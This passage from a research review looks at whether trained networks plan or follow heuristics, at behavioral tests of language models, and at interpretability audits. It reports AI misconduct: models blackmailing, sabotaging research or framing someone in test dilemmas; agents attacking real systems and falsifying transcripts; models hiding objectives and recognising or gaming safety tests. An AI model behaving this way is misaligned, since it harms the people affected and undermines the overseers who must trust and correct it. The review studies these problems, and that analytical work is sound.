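The evidence for planning is better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a type of network that learns the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how boxes move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes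 moves the player in circles, which gives it extra time to compute.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence. They trained a probe to predict, from the network's internal activity, which way the next box to leave each square of the board would move, if any box would. The probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, but it did far better than a similar probe that read the board directly. The predicted directions formed paths that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network abandoned paths that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the network's behavior by changing its internal plan.

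In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then traced much of the mechanism. In certain channels, a high activation at a square means a box there will move in a given direction. The connections between channels work like local rules. One rule extends a path by a square in the same direction, and a weaker one adds a turn. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. If a box has two possible paths, each suppresses the other until only the slightly stronger one remains.

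When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced the rate by only 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. Some of the network is still unexplained, including 21 of its 96 channels.

The researchers fitted this description to the network after the fact, but they then used it to make new predictions that came true. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards. They reasoned that stronger extension rules would keep longer paths stable, and when they multiplied those connections by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. They also noticed that the plan doesn't record a path's length, and that the network usually chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. They used this to get the network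 to take the longer of two paths. They found the same main structures in four other networks they trained separately.

The training reward penalized every step, so the network's internal way of valuing paths differs from the reward, although the difference is harmless here. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Yet its search consists entirely of simple local rules, so the rules and the search are the same process described at two levels.

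### When a rule overrides the search

In Leela, rules and search sometimes favor different moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used the logit lens to read off which move the network would choose if it stopped after any given layer. In many puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but not at the final output. Using criteria like those of Jenner's team, the paper found 8,648 such "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that Leela solved. In 46 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

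The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions. Patching and ablation had effects similar to those in solved puzzles, and probes could still read the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. But 87 percent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. They measured how much each layer's preferred moves improved features such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that these moves became less aggressive and more cautious in the late layers.

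To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers shifted the activations in one late layer to reduce the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats. They had calculated the direction of the shift from ordinary positions rather than puzzles. With this shift, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

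The training objective doesn't explain the mistake. Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93 percent of its weight on the correct move. The network had probably learned to prefer cautious moves in ordinary games, where they usually help, and applied the same preference in rare positions where they lose. The final layer's changes helped on the puzzles that Leela solved.

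The causal tests used only one network, and the measures of safety came from an older chess program, so these measures may not match Leela's own concepts. The study also doesn't explain how the network implements its caution. But it is the best evidence that one network can contain both a search algorithm and rules that override it. Someone who found the algorithm and assumed it determined the move would have been wrong in thousands of positions. Sandmann and colleagues mention similar overrides in language models, where middle layers hold a correct answer but late layers replace it after misleading examples or when the user holds a different view.

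### From a list of rules to a theory

A tally of these studies would not show whether trained networks more often use rules or search. Researchers look for algorithms in chess and Sokoban because they know what search in those games should look like, and Jenner's team discarded the easy positions in which Leela might have relied on simple rules. Most of the networks are also small and do one narrow task. The arithmetic study is the exception in size, but it covers only problems with two numbers. None of these experiments shows how a general-purpose AI agent decides between, say, finishing a task and obeying a request to stop.

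These experiments do show that a list of rules is far from a theory. In the arithmetic models, the rules add up their support for each answer. In the Sokoban network, competing paths suppress each other until one is left, and in Leela a late preference can override an earlier calculation. Nobody derived any of these arrangements from how the network was trained. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, proposes making heuristics the basic object of study and suggests that networks generalize by combining them in ways not covered in training. That could well be right, but it yields predictions only if theorists can also work out which combinations a network will use.

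To test whether a clean theory is likely, researchers could train 20 maze networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They could use ten of them to work out a law for how the networks choose between the cheese and the corner, and then predict what the other ten will do in an unfamiliar kind of maze. A clean theory would look unlikely if, across different laws and tasks, such predictions kept doing no better than always guessing the more common choice, even when the researchers knew every rule in each network and how strong it was. More than a dozen maze networks have given similar results, which is a mild reason to expect better predictions than that.

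It would be just as damaging if each pair of rules needed its own explanation. A network with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs. A theorist who had to measure every pair separately could describe that network but not predict what another network would do.

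## Behavioral tests of language models and how far they generalize

Researchers have not traced the decisions of any large language model as thoroughly as they have traced those of the Sokoban network. But they can have a language model make thousands of choices and look for patterns, without knowing what happens inside it. A theory of heuristic agents would have to explain the results of these behavioral experiments. Work on the theory would also compete with the experiments for researchers' time, because AI companies already use them to find misbehavior and train it away.

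### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The most direct test is to look for one utility function that fits all of a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put together 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because a model may favor whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

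They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and an amount of random variation σ(x), and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average utility split the choices evenly. If x is ahead by exactly the square root in the formula, the model chooses it about 84 percent of the time. The fitted utilities predicted choices they had not been fitted to, and did so more accurately for larger models.

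Larger models also had more consistent preferences. If a model chose between outcomes at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle that a money pump could exploit, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. Their preferences between lotteries also came closer to the expected-utility formula. The utility they gave to a 50 percent chance of $100 was nearly the average of their utilities for $100 and for nothing.

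On this test, large models choose rather like expected-utility maximizers. But any rule that gives each outcome a score yields choices without cycles, even a rule like "pick whatever sounds kinder", so a model could rank 500 sentences consistently without ever acting on the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues checked this partly by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking affects more than one-letter answers, but a maximizer with those utilities would have scored close to 100 percent, and the choices were hypothetical.

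The method also averages out some of the behavior that a theory of heuristic agents would have to explain. It treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent between all outcomes. This correction is sensible for estimating the model's utilities, but if the model is a heuristic agent, "choose the first option" is one of the rules that determine its behavior. Forcing a choice also hides cases where the model would normally refuse to compare two outcomes, because the model has to pick one anyway.

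The results that alarmed the most people are similarly ambiguous. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the implied exchange rate as a hidden value. The two kinds of question may instead activate different rules, in which case the utility function describes the model's choices but doesn't predict its answers to direct questions.

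One of their results is evidence against the classical picture. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. GPT-4o's choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, where the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and this curve fitted better as models got larger. An agent that discounts this way can prefer $1,000 today to $1,200 in a month, but also prefer $1,200 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. If it still discounts this way a year later, it will reverse the second preference, although only the date has changed. By this measure, larger models were less consistent over time, even though their preferences over outcomes were more coherent.

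### Ability, effort and goals

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) draws on the economic literature to break rational decision-making into many small elements, instead of using a single utility function, and works out which elements depend on which. Its benchmark, tried on 14 language models, scores a model on each element and lets users decide how to weigh the scores in a "report card". This works like an exam in rational choice, which is quite different from measuring whether a model's preferences are coherent. A model can explain correctly why nobody should accept a losing cycle of trades and still get caught in one when acting as an agent. A model with perfectly consistent preferences can also fail because it is bad at arithmetic.

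Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness, meaning how far a system's behavior serves some goal. This is difficult because every behavior fits some reward function, even the rule "take the first offer above 6". In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose checking whether a behavior is close to optimal for many reward functions, particularly sparse ones, which reward only a few situations. A robot that reaches its charging station from wherever it starts is close to optimal for a reward given only at the station. A robot that wanders about looks optimal only if nearly every step of its path is rewarded. Xu and Rivera tested their definition only in toy environments.

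For language models, the harder problem is telling whether a model failed because it didn't try or because it wasn't able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities toward a goal. Suppose a model completes each of a task's three steps 90 percent of the time when given that step alone. If it used its abilities fully, it would complete the whole task about 0.9³ = 73 percent of the time. A rate of only 50 percent would suggest that it isn't fully pursuing the goal. Across four main tasks, most of the leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

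*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent by making controlled changes to its environment. The agent coped well with changes that left a task as difficult as before, and with goals that were steps toward another goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behavior. One would expect this from a heuristic agent with a rule about things that look like goals, although a maximizer slightly confused about its task might do the same.

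### Consistent errors and random ones

In *Utility Engineering*, coherence meant that a model's preferences fit together. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead ask whether a model fails in the same way every time. They gave models each task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the consistent part of the error, variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next, and incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two coding agents are each run on the same ten automatic tests and fail one on average. The first always fails the same test, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second fails each test at random 10 percent of the time. Its average score on each test is 0.9 out of 1, which gives a squared bias of 0.01 and a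 variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its incoherence is 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.9.

The researchers measured several language models this way on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. Errors were more incoherent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

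In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks did better, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The networks seem to have learned where to go before they learned to move there reliably.

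Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this only for the kind of task they tested, where they measured bias against a correct answer and believed the training objective was about right. Alignment researchers worry most about cases where developers reward the wrong thing, and Hägele and colleagues warn that in those cases consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

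A model can also be biased without having a goal, for example if it always gives the same wrong value for a physical constant. Variance can hide a goal, as when an agent resists shutdown by pleading on one occasion and by copying itself on another. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the wording of the answers varied, because nobody had defined a correct answer from which to calculate bias.

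These results mostly don't contradict *Utility Engineering*, because the two studies would score the same model very differently. For example, a model might choose A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 70 percent of the time, and A over C 85 percent of the time. One set of utilities fits these numbers almost perfectly, but asking each question once produces a cycle about 15 percent of the time. By the measure in *Utility Engineering*, this model has a coherent utility function with some noise. If A were the correct answer, the other study would count the model's inconsistent answers as variance.

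| Source | What the number measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | How well one utility function predicts stated choices | Whether the model acts on its ranking |
| Raman and colleagues | Skill at each element of rational choice | What the model prefers |
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | Use of existing abilities toward a given goal | What it pursues when nobody gives it a goal |
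| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error that varies between attempts | Whether consistent errors serve a goal |

The tasks also differ in length. A model can choose between two sentences by writing a single letter, while a programming task requires a long series of actions in which small deviations add up. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still lose track of them halfway through a long task. Averaging many attempts reduces the variance, but this doesn't help once an agent has done something it can't undo, such as sending an email. A theory of heuristic agents should predict both findings from how a model was trained, and ideally the task length at which the ranking stops controlling what the model does, but none of these studies attempts this.

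### Better behavior without a theory

Behavioral research has also changed how models act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads a company's email and learns that an employee who is about to wipe the model is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to fix this.

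The researchers first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 invented dilemmas similar to the tests, in which the AI always refused to do the unethical thing. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with an added instruction telling the model to think carefully about its role and to act openly and within the rules, and removed the instruction before training. The new answers contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them worked much better.

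The best method used conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI never faces the dilemma itself and has no tools to misuse. The rates below are averages over three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
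| Similar dilemmas, answers with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehavior rose to 19 percent. In other experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

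Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve models' results on Anthropic's automated audits, which check for misbehavior in a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better on the audits than the models trained on dilemmas, with a small fraction of the text. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on invented dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on those dilemmas.

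This is progress on a serious problem, and it didn't require a theorem about agents. The researchers had informal hypotheses, such as that a model learns more from reasons than from examples of good conduct, and tested them by trying many datasets. The lesson generalizes to some extent. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026), a related project with some of the same researchers, reports that first training models on documents about the principles they should follow also substantially reduced this kind of misbehavior.

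But the results of both projects would have been hard to predict. Few people would have guessed that training a model on advice about someone else's situation would do more good than training it on ten times as much text about the kind of situation being tested. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why models learn the constitution better from documents than from conversations, and that gaps like this limit how well they can predict their methods' effects in new settings. Li and colleagues found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on earlier. A developer who looks only at the examples of good behavior therefore can't tell which rule a model will learn from them.

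Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name, which fits the idea of a heuristic agent particularly well. Its training had apparently tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude. A theory of heuristic agents would be very useful to developers if it could predict such dependencies before a test happened to reveal them.

### Situations nobody has tested

The main argument for theory is that tests cover only a sample of situations, and capable systems will meet situations outside that sample. Passing every test puts a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. A model that misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent tests passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5 percent when p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

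For a model that handles a million conversations a day, that still allows up to a thousand failures daily. More seriously, the calculation covers only situations drawn from the same source as the tests. If none of the 3,000 tests gave the model access to a bank account, the calculation puts no limit on what the model would do with one, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that behavior alone doesn't determine goals, so a model whose goal is to be honest and one whose goal is to look honest may have the same test record.

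A model can also recognize that it may be in a test rather than in real use, which is called evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

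The 96 percent figure weakens the inference from good behavior in tests to good behavior in real use, but it doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96 percent of runs. A model that was equally suspicious in real use couldn't distinguish it from a test, and its suspicion would do little harm to the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model misbehaves whenever it believes nobody is testing it. If such a model recognized only 10 percent of tests, 20 clean results would all but rule out that possibility. If it recognized 96 percent of them, it would pass 20 independent tests with probability 0.96^20, or about 44 percent, and the developer's estimate should fall only from 10 percent to about 5.

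Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for had a significant effect, which was positive when the description was correct and negative when it was wrong.

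The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found something closer to the usual fear that models behave better when they know they are being tested. One added line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark for measuring agents' behavior, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single environment. The result may also agree with Hsu and Arnesen more than it seems to, because the added line mentions behavior, which hints at what the test is for.

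Developers therefore need to know how much, and in what direction, awareness of a test changes a model's behavior, and they often don't. Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 judged from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Chinese developers face the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

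As models recognize more tests, passing one becomes weaker evidence in a model's favor, but failing one still counts against it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

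### When testing is enough

Empiricists can reasonably reply to the argument from untested situations that no engineer tests every situation, yet most technology works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it acts until the 1970s. In the meantime, doctors relied on trials and experience. When researchers linked the drug to a rare illness in feverish children, doctors stopped giving it to them. Similarly, AI developers could test models in as many ways as possible, monitor them in use and correct them repeatedly.

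OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that ordinary tests cover too little, are unrepresentative and may be recognized as tests by the models. To predict how a new model would behave after release, the researchers took real conversations, removed identifying details, kept the opening of each and let the model continue. In trials with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, and it uncovered hidden misbehavior. OpenAI now uses it alongside other safety checks, according to the company's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

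For ordinary conversations, this answers much of the sampling argument, since the tests come from the same source as real use. *Teaching Claude Why* also supports the reply. Kutasov and colleagues kept some evaluations out of training to find out which improvements were real, and so discovered, without any theory, that training on test-like dilemmas was a poor fix.

The reply gets weaker as future use departs from past use. OpenAI researchers note that the ways people use AI have shifted significantly in a few years, so older public conversations may not bring out the failures of current models. People will also use a model with new abilities for new tasks, and there will be no records of those tasks to replay. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* makes the same point about evaluation awareness. Researchers need data from deployment to check whether a test is realistic or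 whether an indirect sign of awareness can be trusted. Those data arrive too late if the concern is what a system will do the first time it could cause a catastrophe.

Correction also requires that somebody notices the failure and can still do something about it. This was true of aspirin, which harmed few of its users and could not deceive its manufacturers, and it is true of a chatbot that gives rude answers. It would not be true of an AI system that hid its mistakes from the people who monitor it, or that failed once in a way nobody could reverse. And if developers train a model on every test it fails, the tests gradually stop measuring how it behaves outside them. Kutasov and colleagues warn of this in their own work, where training on dilemmas resembling the tests made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

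A theory would not automatically avoid this problem, because its predictions about an untested situation depend on assumptions that have to hold there too, and only experiments can show how far such assumptions usually hold. Aircraft engineers can trust a wing in weather it has never flown in because they know which differences matter, such as load and temperature, and have tested how materials respond to them. Nobody has a corresponding list of the differences that matter for a language model. The researchers found that the character's name was one of them when they tried other names.

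## What interpretability has achieved without a theory of agency

Interpretability researchers have uncovered a hidden objective in a language model and traced strange behavior to its cause, all without a theory of agency. If they can keep doing this as models become more capable, a theory of heuristic agents will have less to add.

### Features and circuits

A single number among a language model's activations rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for features, properties the model represents, such as "this text is about the color green". According to the superposition hypothesis, a model has more features than numbers to store them in, so the features overlap. For example, it could fit three features into two numbers by giving them directions 120 degrees apart, as long as more than one of them is rarely active at a time.

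A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping features. It rewrites an activation h as a weighted sum of directions d from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training penalizes the autoencoder for using too many directions at once, so most of the weights are zero for any given activation. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. To find a circuit, a group of connected features that produces some behavior, they estimate how much each feature affects later features and the output. They can then test the circuit by steering, which means strengthening or suppressing a feature while the model runs.

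Names given this way can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green". When researchers asked a model for the color of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character color codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green and suppressed the second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

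In a preliminary test, the researchers took ten groups of similar-looking features, each with only one feature that affected the model's answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when given only the texts that activate each feature. It scored 0.355 with information about what each feature connects to and which words it promotes.

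### Translating activations into text

A newer method turns activations directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original:

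score = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A pair that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, but in practice the descriptions stay readable and become more informative.

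The method has already solved some practical problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

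The researchers can also edit a description and feed the result back into the model. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output.

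The main weakness is that the verbalizer can confabulate, for example by quoting a sentence that the text doesn't contain. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighboring positions in the text are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that in openly available models, unsupported details increased during training even as the descriptions became better for predicting behavior. Chen's modified training method curbs the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that performance on auditing tasks always improves early in training, but that too much training can make it worse on some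 tasks.

These problems are unsurprising, because the score measures how well a description lets an activation be rebuilt, not how well it explains what the model is doing. Suppose a model's representation that it may be in a test accounts for 1 percent of the variance in its activations. A verbalizer that never mentioned this would lose only about 0.01 on the score, even though it might be the only thing an auditor cares about.

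### Looking for a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) is the best-known test of whether researchers can find a hidden goal. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to keep its objective secret. The model also exploited flaws that it knew only from the documents, so it had learned more than the specific behaviors it was rewarded for.

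Four teams who knew none of this examined the model for anything concerning and tried to find the cause. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioral techniques and searches of the training data. One behavioral technique was to have the model write the user's next message, since a model that has learned to conceal something as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find the objective.

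This result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the three successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, and either might have been enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents acting as auditors. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed even if neither they nor the autoencoder had seen the data that produced the objective. This is probably the strongest comparable result of 2026, because it doesn't depend on the training data that helped the human teams.

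A broader comparison from earlier that year is less favorable. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country. Some models learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

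| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts to write the user's message | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own answer | No | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. The tools made little difference on models trained on example conversations, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. The agent often used a tool too little, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better, and the benchmark did not include natural language autoencoders.

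All of these audits concern behavior that researchers planted. Investigators of real incidents have sometimes had much less to work with. In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The outside investigators relied on transcripts of what the agents had written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in the 91-page report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't query the main model. Nobody got to try interpretability in this case, so the incident isn't an example of it failing.

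### Full explanation or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a full explanation of neural networks. The ambitious camp wants to break a network into parts people can understand and describe how those parts produce its behavior. The pragmatic camp wants tools that solve particular safety problems, even if most of the network remains unexplained.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from the first camp to the second. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the team was disappointed with progress toward full explanations, including its own. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations using few features. But nobody could say how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what a somewhat smaller error meant. The team had also predicted that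 classifiers built from these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

Some interpretability researchers now choose a goal that matters for safety and a task on current models that measures progress toward it, then try the simplest methods first. Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misbehavior on existing tests had dropped to 0 percent, largely because it recognized them as tests. The researchers calculated a direction for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it from the model's activations, misbehavior rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better.

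The 8 percent is hard to interpret, because changing a model's activations could cause misbehavior as well as reveal it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects are difficult to rule out. But the test had stopped being informative, and the researchers made it at least somewhat informative again without knowing much about how the model works.

Nanda and colleagues also list obstacles to a full explanation. Features can be spread over several layers. Agents act over many turns and use outside tools, which complicates any account of what they compute. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate and hide what it did. The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but expects that one more researcher will usually do more good on practical tasks.

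An objection to this strategy is that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work by naming a benefit it would bring within ten years, the period in which Nanda's team wants its own work to be useful. The team allows curiosity-driven research, but asks researchers to limit their exploration time and then test what they have learned on a task. That seems a reasonable safeguard for experiments, but it would probably rule out a theory of heuristic agents that needed several years to produce its first prediction.

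The ambitious camp has some new evidence from Goodfire, an interpretability startup, which argues that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than people assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. Goodfire also reports that most neurons have a single combination of context and function. If this holds for the largest models, a full explanation may be more feasible than Nanda's team thinks. However, loss is an average over ordinary text, so a small increase could hide a large change in rare situations, such as when a model gets the chance to avoid shutdown.

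Anthropic's interpretability team, long the most prominent group pursuing full explanations, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which has been difficult. Anthropic now uses translation tools as the basis for monitors in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the primary defense.

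The change happened partly because reading what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

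The update weakens the hope that interpretability will soon explain networks completely enough to make a separate theory of agents unnecessary. It doesn't show that such a theory is feasible, and Anthropic responded to the difficulty with more experiments rather than more theorems. But long-term theoretical work is probably more neglected now, since two leading teams have moved toward nearer-term goals.

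### Which definitions are missing

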